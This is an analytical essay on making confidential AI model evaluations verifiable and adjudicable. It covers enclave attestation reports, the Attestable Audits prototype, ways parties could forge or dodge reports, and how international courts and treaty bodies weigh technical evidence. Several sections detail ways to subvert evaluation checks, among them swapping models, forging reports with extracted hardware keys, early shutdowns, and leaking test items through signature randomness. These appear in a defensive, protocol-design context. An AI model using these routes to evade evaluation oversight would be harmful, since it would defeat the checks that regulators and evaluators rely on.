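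The adjudicator cannot choose a report's random string after the session, but it can help date the report by issuing a string beforehand. If it issues the string on the morning of the session and receives the hash of a report containing the string that evening, the hardware must have signed the report between those two times. The date printed in a report proves much less, because whoever forges the report also chooses the date.

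### Putting the whole evaluation into 64 bytes

The caller data is too small to hold a full record of an evaluation, but it can hold the record's hash. In the example with 1,000 test items, the program could hash a record that contains the session's identifier, the adjudicator's random string, the commitment to the weights, the Merkle root of the items, the agreed settings and the score of 620. If the score is confidential, the record also needs a salt, because otherwise someone could find the score by trying all 1,001 possibilities.

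1. The enclave starts, creates a key pair and puts the public key into a first report. Both parties check this report.
2. Each party encrypts its secret under that public key and signs the upload with its own registered key.
3. The program decrypts the weights and items, and computes the commitment and the Merkle root from them.
4. It runs the test, hashes the record and requests the final report.

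Step 3 is necessary because the measurement covers the code present at the start and not the weights that arrive later. If the program merely copied the commitment from the developer's message, the report would provide no evidence about the model that ran.

The signatures in step 2 show who sent each file. The hardware can attest to which files the enclave received, but not to who sent them, so without the developer's signature a dishonest evaluator could upload a weaker model in the developer's name and then accuse the developer of cheating. The program should also issue a report when a file does not match its commitment, because stopping without one would protect the test but leave no evidence. Since someone may upload the wrong file by accident, a first mismatch should lead to a second attempt, not a penalty.

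| Violation | What the report adds |
|---|---|
| The developer swaps the model | The weights it uploaded and signed do not match its commitment |
| The evaluator changes the items | The items it uploaded and signed do not match its root |
| A party misreports the score | The true score, which contradicts the one the party signed |
| A party signs conflicting commitments | Which of the two models or test sets actually ran |
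| A party reads the other's secret | Nothing, unless the approved program itself leaked it |

The enclave should prevent the last violation, but someone who breaks into it leaves no trace in the report.

### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a prototype of such an evaluation. The design has three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the developer's model and attests that the smaller version came from the full one. In the second, the developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads its test code and data. The enclave runs the test, and the result goes into a public log with an attestation report. In the third, an enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, then serves the model to customers.

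Unlike the earlier methods, the third stage stops a developer from having a weaker model tested and secretly selling a different one, provided customers accept only answers from an enclave that loads the tested model. Each answer comes with a report linking the model, prompt, answer and test result, which a user could show to a regulator as proof of a failing that the audit missed.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, the enclave service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The enclaves had no GPU access, so Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which test summarization, responses to toxic messages, and knowledge through multiple-choice questions.

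| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent. It more than doubled the price, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio without an enclave, and the ratio with one is about 48. At 1.84 tokens per second, the prototype would take 30 hours to generate 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, compared with less than 17 minutes on the GPU.

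Compression can reduce a model's quality, and it also weakens the attestation report as evidence. The report can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Their multiple-choice results differ by 7.5 percentage points, although other settings also differed. A developer accused of cheating on a test of dangerous abilities could fairly object that the enclave had tested a different model.

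The paper's text is also inconsistent with its pseudocode. In the text, the report ties the score to the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the hardware signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the score separately. A report built that way would not expose a party that changed the score from 620 to 540. Including the score in the hash is an easy fix, but an adjudicator should have someone check that the code does this before the evaluation.

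### A commercial model in an enclave

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public. In the 2026 evaluation, both sides used confidential material. Trask and colleagues report that Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The enclave combined an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues published no scores.

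The pilot was meant to keep secrets, and it would have been a poor source of evidence against Google. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so an adjudicator would have had to trust the company accused of cheating. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, because these take private signing keys as inputs. Some of Google's code for running the model also remained uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. The plan had been to let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts called only approved functions that cannot send data out, but rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule was too much work.

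Speed is no longer a serious obstacle on GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead below 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a noticeable delay for users, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports almost no slowdown on newer chips after software and settings changes. Model size is still a limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

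Other proposals concern the form of the evidence. Bicakci designed an "attested evaluation bundle" for agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. It combines the attestation report with the model's output, a timestamp from an outside authority, and hashes of the application and the model's full input. A key created inside the enclave for that session signs the bundle, and the attestation report authenticates the key. An evaluation could use the same method to sign every answer, with salted hashes in place of the text. Bicakci's design has not been built. AMD, Intel and Microsoft support TRACE, an open format for attested records that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. A common format would let an adjudicator read reports from different manufacturers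 with the same software, but would not make the reports more trustworthy.

### Early exits and leaks

Accountability can fail if the enclave stops before it issues the report. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the party that rents the machine has one special privilege, the ability to switch it off. A developer renting the machine could do this if it expected a bad score, then blame a power cut. To prevent this, the enclave can send the encrypted final report to the adjudicator before either party learns the score. The developer can still switch off the machine, but without knowing whether that would help.

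The certificate contains hashes, a score and hardware details, but no weights or test items. Its signature could still serve as a subliminal channel, because this version of ECDSA uses a 384-bit random number. If a manufacturer had built its chips to read test items and hide them in signatures, six reports could carry the 2,000-bit answer key of a multiple-choice test. The number of reports per session should therefore be small and fixed in advance.

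Attestation also does not show where a machine is located. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a user could verify a genuine enclave and still send data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A party that relies on the report alone could expose its secret even though the report is valid.

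### What happens when a key escapes

Defamation-freeness is much weaker for an attestation report than for a signed transcript. A transcript can incriminate the developer only if it is signed with the developer's own key, which the developer can guard. An attestation report is signed with a hardware key and can incriminate either party, and neither party controls every copy of that key that might exist. Whoever obtains the signing key of one genuine chip can forge a report with the approved measurement, any commitment and any score. If the agreement accepts every chip of a certain type, that key can come from any compromised machine with such a chip, anywhere in the world.

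Researchers have published attacks that extract attestation signing keys from current hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that releases encrypted weights only to attested machines, and points out that a report signed with an extracted key passes the same checks as a real one. Nobody can calculate the probability that someone has extracted a particular key, and it should not be treated as negligible.

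A developer that did swap its model can also exploit this weakness by dismissing a genuine report as the evaluator's forgery and citing the published research in support. The adjudicator then has to judge how likely it is that the evaluator had a key. Requiring each party to sign its uploads limits the damage, because a forger who wants to show that the developer uploaded the wrong weights also needs the developer's signature on that upload. This doesn't prevent forged scores, which don't need the developer's signature.

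The manufacturers' guidance deals mainly with keeping machines up to date. AMD tells users to always run the latest firmware their system supports, and Intel's verification process checks firmware versions and revocation lists. These measures help protect future evaluations, but an adjudicator cannot use them to determine whether someone had already copied the key that signed an old report.

### A manufacturer in one side's country

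Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave, and that many users can consider this unlikely. A government in a dispute with another cannot assume that it is unlikely. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. If an American evaluator accused a Chinese developer on the basis of attestation reports from their chips, China could say that Washington had ordered a manufacturer to certify a false key. China could cast doubt on the reports without proving this. Bicakci accepts that states with inside knowledge of a processor's design might be able to forge reports, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes attestation from hardware inside a rival's data center as insufficient by itself against a state.

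The same report would be stronger evidence against an American developer, since an American manufacturer has little reason to forge evidence for China. But China could have extracted a key from a chip it bought and used it to forge the report. Both sides can therefore challenge reports against them, but on different grounds, and the adjudicator should consider how the particular accuser could have forged the report.

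### Two manufacturers

The parties can run the evaluation in two enclaves from different manufacturers and convict only if both reports agree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an accuser has a 1 percent chance of being able to forge a report from either make, and that the two chances are independent. Its chance of forging both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

Schnabl and colleagues point out the cost, which is that both enclaves hold the secrets and either one can leak them. If each also has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of losing the secrets rises from 1 percent to

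1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

The rule also lets a guilty party avoid conviction if it can corrupt one of the two reports, because the adjudicator cannot convict when the reports disagree. A disagreement should therefore lead to a new run under closer supervision.

Independence is hard to achieve. An Intel machine and an AMD machine may both use Nvidia GPUs, and a flaw in the GPUs would affect both machines. If the GPUs also differ, rounding can make two honest runs produce slightly different answers, so the parties would have to agree beforehand how far apart two honest scores may be.

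### Keys from both sides and a locked room

Another remedy adds signatures that do not depend on the manufacturer. Each party installs a small signing device next to the enclave, and both devices sign the final report. This follows the principle of Simmons's chain of devices in the borehole. Someone who later extracts the chip's key would still need both devices' keys to forge a report. The devices should sign a salted hash of the report before anyone knows the score, because otherwise the accused's device could withhold its signature. The signatures prove only that the report came out of this machine during the session, so if the chip was already compromised, the devices would sign a false score.

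Physical custody reduces that risk. The parties can buy 100 identical machines and draw one at random shortly before the evaluation. If one side has secretly compromised five of them, the chance of drawing one of those is 5 percent. The parties then record the chip's public key with the adjudicator, lock the machine in a tamper-evident enclosure, and jointly keep or destroy it afterwards. Because the key is on record, a forger cannot use a compromised chip elsewhere or a new key that the manufacturer certifies later. Recording the key does not help if the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's secrets.

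The cost of custody is mostly staff and buildings. Custody also removes one advantage of enclaves, which is that a party can check a machine on another continent. Rival states probably need custody anyway, but companies that trust the same manufacturer may not.

### Reports signed before a flaw became known

A report that looked sound at the time of the session may become doubtful if a firmware flaw is discovered later. An adjudicator can use the version numbers in the report to check whether the machine ran the affected firmware. According to Trask and colleagues, the signing key depends on these version numbers, so a platform cannot report a version that it does not run. On AMD machines, the owner can also commit the installed firmware, which prevents a return to an earlier version, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The parties should commit the firmware before the session and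 set a minimum version in the agreement.

As with signed transcripts, depositing a report's hash with the adjudicator protects the report against doubts about keys extracted later. But someone who already knew of a flaw in the enclave could have forged the report before the deposit, even if researchers published the flaw only afterwards. Researchers often warn a manufacturer months before they publish, and an intelligence service may have known of the flaw for years without telling anyone.

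An agreement could settle the consequences in advance:

- If the adjudicator received the hash before the flaw became public, the report remains admissible, but a conviction also requires independent support, such as custody records or a second manufacturer's report.
- If it received the hash afterwards and the machine still had the flaw, the report can justify an investigation but not a conviction.
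- If nobody deposited the hash and the report first appears after publication, the adjudicator disregards it.

A manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate after a compromise, but the revocation alone may not show when the compromise happened. The manufacturer also controls the revocation list, so it could discredit an inconvenient report by revoking the certificate of the chip that produced it. The adjudicator should compare the list archived on the day of the session with the current one, and ask why the chip was revoked if it appears only on the current list.

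Chan and colleagues suggest treating attested results as provisional. In their system, others can challenge a result for a limited time, and a random draw selects fewer than 1 percent of results for a zero-knowledge proof. For a single important evaluation, the parties could keep the sealed weights and items for a year and rerun the test on another manufacturer's hardware if anyone challenges the report. Both sides would have to agree to keep their secrets in storage that long, and a developer that expects to win any challenge to the report's authenticity would have a strong reason to refuse.

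## How international bodies handle technical and secret evidence

Any proof of cheating needs an institution to accept it. No international court or treaty body appears to have ruled on a certificate of cheating, but several have judged accusations based on technical or secret evidence. These bodies differ in who decides, who may see the secret evidence, how strong the proof must be and who checks the technical claim.

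| Body | Who decides | Who may see the secret | Standard of proof | Who checks the technical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Judges | The judges and the opposing state | No fixed standard, but "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges | The parties' experts, sometimes the Court's own |
| World Trade Organization | A panel, usually of three people | The panel and approved people on each side | An objective assessment of the facts | The panel, which may consult experts |
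| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states | Inspectors, within limits | No fixed standard | Inspectors and approved laboratories |
| Nuclear safeguards | A board of 35 states | The agency's staff | The board may act if the agency cannot rule out diversion | Inspectors and the agency's analysts |
| Test-ban treaty (not yet in force) | Member states | All members see the monitoring data, but national intelligence stays with its owner | None, but an inspection needs 30 of 51 votes | A data center and national experts |

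### Judges who weigh everything

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. An AI company cannot sue or be sued there, so its government would have to take up the case. Few rules limit what evidence the judges may admit, and they decide how much weight to give each item. The Court's Statute allows them to ask a state for documents, formally note a refusal and appoint experts.

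The Court used all three powers in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not search Albania for proof that it had known of the mines. In 1949 the Court held that a victim in this position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because the accused state controls the territory where the proof would be. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Naval officers appointed by the Court visited the coast and concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying. The Court held Albania responsible, although nobody had established who laid the mines.

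In the same case, the Court asked Britain for naval orders that bore on whether its ships' passage had been innocent. Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal and decided the question based on how the ships had behaved.

In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the Court again declined to press for secret documents, refusing Bosnia's request that it order Serbia to produce unredacted minutes of its Supreme Defense Council. It also required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of such gravity. An accuser therefore could not count on the ICJ to automatically penalize a developer that refuses to open a commitment. If the parties want a refusal to count against the accused, they have to write that into their agreement.

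Some of the Court's own members have criticized how it handles science. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina accused Uruguay of letting a factory pollute a shared river. Scientists addressed the Court as members of each side's legal team, so the other side could not question them as witnesses. The majority criticized this practice but weighed the conflicting data without appointing experts. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, arguing that the Court could not properly assess such complex evidence alone. The Statute also allows for assessors, specialists who sit with the judges but have no vote. In a dispute over a certificate, an assessor could explain during deliberations what a valid signature does and does not establish.

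Each side in an ICJ case normally receives every document the other side submits. This rules out evidence that only the judges may see, but it works for a well-designed certificate, which reveals no secrets even to the accused.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality advisers

Trade disputes often depend on prices, loan terms and other company secrets. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the complaining government must first present enough evidence to raise a presumption that the other side broke the rules, which the other side must then rebut. Panels can adopt special procedures for confidential business information. In the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, approved representatives could read the most sensitive files only at secure sites, and the panels removed confidential details from the published reports.

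WTO judges have gone further than the ICJ on withheld evidence. In a case Brazil brought over aircraft subsidies, Canada refused the panel's request for information about how a sale of regional jets was financed. The panel did not infer from the refusal that the information would have hurt Canada's case, and Brazil lost that part of the dispute. On appeal in 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that a panel may draw inferences from a refusal. It said it might well have drawn that inference itself, but it let the panel's decision stand.

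The WTO's procedures let the panel and the opponent's representatives see the secret, which neither side of a confidential AI evaluation would allow. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organization in The Hague that administers disputes involving states and private parties, has a procedure that fits better. Under its 2011 rules for outer-space disputes, arbitrators can appoint a confidentiality adviser, who reads the secret material and answers specific questions about it without showing it to the arbitrators or the other party.

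An adviser could report whether a test item labeled "refuse" was dangerous, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot establish. The parties would have to trust the adviser with the items, so they should use an adviser only for questions that a program cannot answer.

### Inspectors who see only part of the site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their traces. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If one building out of 20 hides the violation and the inspectors choose five, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. A state that gives less than full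 access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way.

Managed access to a data center could work similarly. Inspectors might choose machines at random and learn only whether the loaded weights match a commitment. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure has little practical record, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

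In 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for technical help. OPCW staff collected samples, and approved laboratories analyzed them. The public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but only a classified report for member states gave its name and structure. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility, and the OPCW did not say who was responsible.

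A certificate of cheating would be similarly limited if it proved that a key signed a false message but not who used the key. The OPCW later created a separate team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. That team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is much lower than the ICJ's for genocide. The convention also provides for a commission to settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. An AI adjudicator would need something similar if it held any secrets, such as sealed test items.

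The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Its inspectors report noncompliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that safeguards agreements forbid the agency from publishing what it learns through them or passing it to any state, organization or person. The standard agreement does allow limited reports to the board.

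Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that none has occurred. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's study of how international organizations handle such cases, describes how the board used this ground against North Korea in 2003, along with a finding of noncompliance. An AI adjudicator could likewise report a model as unverified if the developer cannot prove that it ran the committed model.

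Secret evidence caused more trouble in the IAEA's dispute with Iran. Member states had given the agency documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. In 2008 the agency asked Iran to respond, but it could not give Iran copies of some of the documents behind its concerns. Iran called the allegations baseless and the documents forgeries. The agency compared the material with information from other sources, and in 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Reaching that conclusion took years, partly because Iran could not examine all the evidence and the agency had no simple way to prove it was authentic.

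### A data center that does not judge

The test-ban treaty separates technical analysis from judgment. Its data center in Vienna sends all members both the raw monitoring data and its own analysis. The protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, has the center filter out events that look natural and show numerically how well each event meets the screening criteria. Members remain responsible for deciding what an event was. Any member can also ask the center for help analyzing its own data, but the result counts as that member's product, not the organization's finding.

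Ifft explains that many governments need technical help because a country like Bolivia, for example, can hardly assess technical allegations about Iran on its own. Most governments would depend just as much on outside experts when they receive a certificate of cheating. A technical office could run the checking program for everyone and report "valid under version 3 of the rules". Governments would then decide how to respond.

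An international body may not act even on good evidence. Once the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council, so 22 members can block one by opposing it or abstaining. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations and may lose its right to request inspections for a time. An approved inspection can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, and the team may not include nationals of the accusing or inspected state. An AI agreement could apply the same nationality rule to the experts who check a certificate.

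A member can also base its request on data from its own satellites and sensors. Chalmers and Wingo warn that it may be unwilling to share this evidence because doing so would reveal its collection methods, and that other members may not understand or trust what it does share. Ifft suggests a compromise in which a state tells inspectors where to look without saying how it knows. In an AI evaluation, a secret tip could likewise lead the adjudicator to order a rerun of particular answers, which would then supply the evidence. Ifft also describes how this can fail. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors incriminating information but did not deliver it, either because it released only part of what it had or because the information did not exist.

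Before asking for an inspection, members should whenever possible try to resolve their suspicions with the accused state, which has 48 hours to answer a direct request. Chalmers and Wingo argue that it is easier for states to build confidence in private than to resolve an accusation in public. A private stage would give a developer time to report a stolen key or a computer that signed twice after a crash. But a guilty developer that can settle privately loses less when caught, so in the earlier example the detection rate needed for deterrence would rise from 10 percent to 67 percent. The agreement could keep the first 48 hours private and require publication afterward unless the accused has refuted the charge.

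### A valid certificate and a doubtful assumption

All these bodies judge credibility by considering whether a witness has reason to lie, whether independent sources agree and what an accused state might be hiding. A program that checks a certificate outputs "valid" or "invalid", and two honest people who run it get the same result. But the certificate's value as evidence depends on assumptions that the program does not check, and judges have to weigh those like any other disputed fact.

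Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators conduct 100,000 evaluations. In 1,000 of them the developer cheats, and the protocol catches half, which produces 500 genuine certificates. In the other 99,000, thieves steal one honest developer's key in every 1,000 and use it to frame the developer, which produces 99 false certificates. All 599 certificates pass the check, but the share that names a real cheater is only

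500 / 599 = 83%.

That might justify an investigation, but it is hardly "fully conclusive". If better protection of the keys reduces framing to one case in 100,000, with no change to the mathematics of the signature, there is only about one false certificate and the share rises to 99.8 percent.

Judges could also misread a deterrence factor of 50 percent to mean that half of all certificates are false. An expert should correct this before the accused developer's lawyer exploits it.

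Different people have to vouch for each assumption:

- **The signature scheme is secure.** Cryptographers and standards bodies can testify to this, but rivals may not trust each other's standards. In 2014 NIST dropped a random number generator from its recommendations after reports that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. The parties could sign every message under both an American and a Chinese standard, so that a forger would have to break both.
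- **The key belonged to the accused and stayed secret.** The registry can confirm the first part. The second depends on custody records and on the accused itself.
- **The checking program is correct.** Each side can have its own programmers write a version and compare the results on thousands of test cases.
- **The hardware is genuine.** Only the manufacturer, which may be based in the accuser's country, can vouch for some of this.

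In late 2026, US officials and six technology companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even if that assessment is correct, an international adjudicator could not rely on it alone, because the US government or one of the companies might be a party to the dispute. The adjudicator would need an assessment by cryptographers whom both sides had accepted beforehand.

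### Courts and mathematical evidence

National courts already accept digital signatures and hashes. In the European Union, a qualified electronic signature, the most strictly regulated kind, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Since 2017, US federal rules have let a qualified person certify that a copy of a file is authentic, typically by comparing hashes. In 2018, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China accepted web pages as evidence of copyright infringement after checking their hashes against records on a blockchain. In all three systems, these techniques help establish who signed a file or whether anyone changed it, but the court still decides whether the contents are true.

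No ICJ judgment appears to have depended on a digital signature. In 2020, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on a case involving altered data. Russian authorities had given the World Anti-Doping Agency data from the Moscow testing laboratory. The agency compared it with an earlier copy from a whistleblower, and its experts found deletions and changes. The arbitrators accepted that someone had manipulated the data, but they imposed two years of sanctions instead of the four the agency wanted. If the laboratory had deposited a signed hash of its database each day, the experts could have identified an altered version much more easily.

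Courts have also gone wrong by trusting numbers without examining the assumptions behind them. At the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of killing her two babies, an expert put the chance of two natural crib deaths in such a family at one in 73 million. He had squared the chance of a single death, one in 8,543, which is correct only if the deaths are independent. A shared genetic or environmental cause would make them dependent. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003. A forgery probability of one in 2¹²⁸ could mislead judges in the same way if they forget that it assumes the key is secret.

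British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many on the basis of figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. English law presumed a computer was working properly unless someone offered evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little access to the system. An adjudicator should therefore not presume that its checking program is correct, and the accused should be able to inspect and run the code.

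### Known facts and a disputed rule: the SS-23 missiles

Sound evidence does not settle a dispute if the parties disagree about what the rule forbids. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate several types of missiles, including the Soviet SS-23. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Moscow had declared 239 SS-23s and that US inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of them.

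In 1990, however, East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s of its own. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of the missiles to its allies two years before signing the treaty, with 24 each going to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany (Arms Control Association, *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s*, 1997). These were almost a quarter of the 311 declared and transferred missiles. The inspectors had correctly counted the missiles that Moscow declared, but they had no list of the others.

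Moscow replied that it had not violated the treaty, because it had handed over the missiles before the signing and the three countries were not parties. Washington answered that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, since it should have declared all SS-23s. Paula DeSutter, who headed the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, explains in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that the treaty banned possession, so the legal difficulty was whether the Soviet Union still "possessed" missiles that stood in other countries.

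American officials looked for evidence of who really controlled the missiles. They found that each had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead, and that the Soviet Union had supplied conventional warheads for only half of them. In February 1991 the US government accused Moscow of bad faith but did not decide who possessed the missiles. In September it concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the treaty, as The Foreign Service Journal also records. By then nobody disputed the missiles' existence or location, so more precise evidence of either would not have changed the argument.

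An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose it requires a developer to submit every model it "possesses" above a certain size. Shortly before the agreement takes effect, the developer transfers its most dangerous model to a partner in a country outside the agreement. The evaluator later obtains a signed message showing that the partner runs this model. The signature is valid, but whether the developer broke the rule depends on the meaning of "possesses". The drafters could define possession as control, such as the ability to decrypt the weights, install an update or order the partner to delete the model.

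The rule against swapping models needs the same care. If a developer compresses the committed weights to make them run faster, the hash changes, and the two sides may agree on every number but still dispute whether this is a "different" model. The simplest solution is to prohibit changing the hash without prior notice. Even a harmless compression would then break the rule if it were unannounced, so the penalty should depend on how the change affected the model.

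According to The Foreign Service Journal, US assessments of treaty compliance use phrases such as "likely violation" when the data or the obligations are unclear. A reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether the evidence was weak or the rule was unclear. An adjudicator should therefore state separately whether the certificate is valid and then whether the proven act breaks the agreement.

### What exists for AI at the end of 2026

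At the end of 2026, no standing international body appears to have the power to rule that a developer or evaluator cheated in an AI evaluation. The most prominent new arrangement is the dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Later that month they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

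Either government could use the channel to accuse the other, but neither statement provides for anyone to decide whether an accusation is true. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

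At their November summit in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so an adjudicator would have no agreed text to apply.

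Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board. CNA reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first review by the board committees by January 31, 2027.

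The auditor comes closest to a neutral technical expert, but it assesses whether a company's own controls work. The company hires it, and the board committee receives its reports. The published terms include no procedure for an outside evaluator to bring a complaint, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. An auditor could still be a useful witness. If it had recorded the hash of a company's model before an evaluation, that record could later show which model the company was selling at the time.

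The Federal Trade Commission has more power, and Baker Botts expects its current investigation of AI companies to compel testimony and documents. The commission might pursue a company that misled American customers about a test score, but a foreign government accused of cheating would not accept it as neutral. The new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior US officials, has 120 days to write a report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter covers whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches. The group has no mandate to rule on disputes between states.

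Other international bodies are new or advisory. In July, 29 countries signed on to an AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai, which Quartz (2026) describes as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative with 35 member countries. A developer from a country in one group would have reason to distrust a ruling by the other. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it summarizes research and does not investigate accusations.

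For now, the parties would have to arrange their own adjudicator. A developer and an evaluator could agree in their contract to send disputes to arbitration and name the experts who will check the certificates. Two governments could do the same by treaty, or accept the ICJ's jurisdiction for this purpose. They have to do this before the evaluation, because a party that already faces a valid certificate has little reason to agree to a judge.

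## An evidence file an adjudicator could check

An adjudicator named before the evaluation can also tell the parties what form an accusation must take. No existing standard defines an evidence file for such accusations. The format below is a new proposal that combines the mechanisms described so far, and nobody has built or tested it.

### What the file contains

The accuser sends one file with eight fields.

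| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Accusation | The accused party and the number of the rule it broke |
| 2. Agreement | Hashes of the signed agreement and the test program |
| 3. Keys | Registry entries for both parties on the relevant dates |
| 4. Commitments | The commitments to the weights and test items, with proof of when each party deposited them |
| 5. Messages | The signed outline of the session, plus the contents and salts of the messages that matter |
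| 6. Proof | A certificate, zero-knowledge proof or attestation report, if the rule requires one |
| 7. Assumptions | Whatever the result depends on that a program cannot check |
| 8. Verifier | The hash of the checking program and the result it should give |

The rule in field 1 has to be precise enough for a program to apply. "The developer misreported the score" is too vague. A usable version, here called rule 3, says that a party breaks the rule if:

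1. it signed two messages with its registered key,
2. both messages name the same session,
3. both are of the kind "final score", and
4. the scores in them differ.

The program must compare the scores, not their hashes. The salts give the same score a different hash each time, so a program that compared only the hashes would convict a party that had honestly reported 620 twice.

The adjudicator should take fields 2 to 4 from its own records and the key registry, and use the accuser's copies only for comparison. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could submit an earlier draft of the agreement with a stricter rule, and all the hashes in the file would still be consistent.

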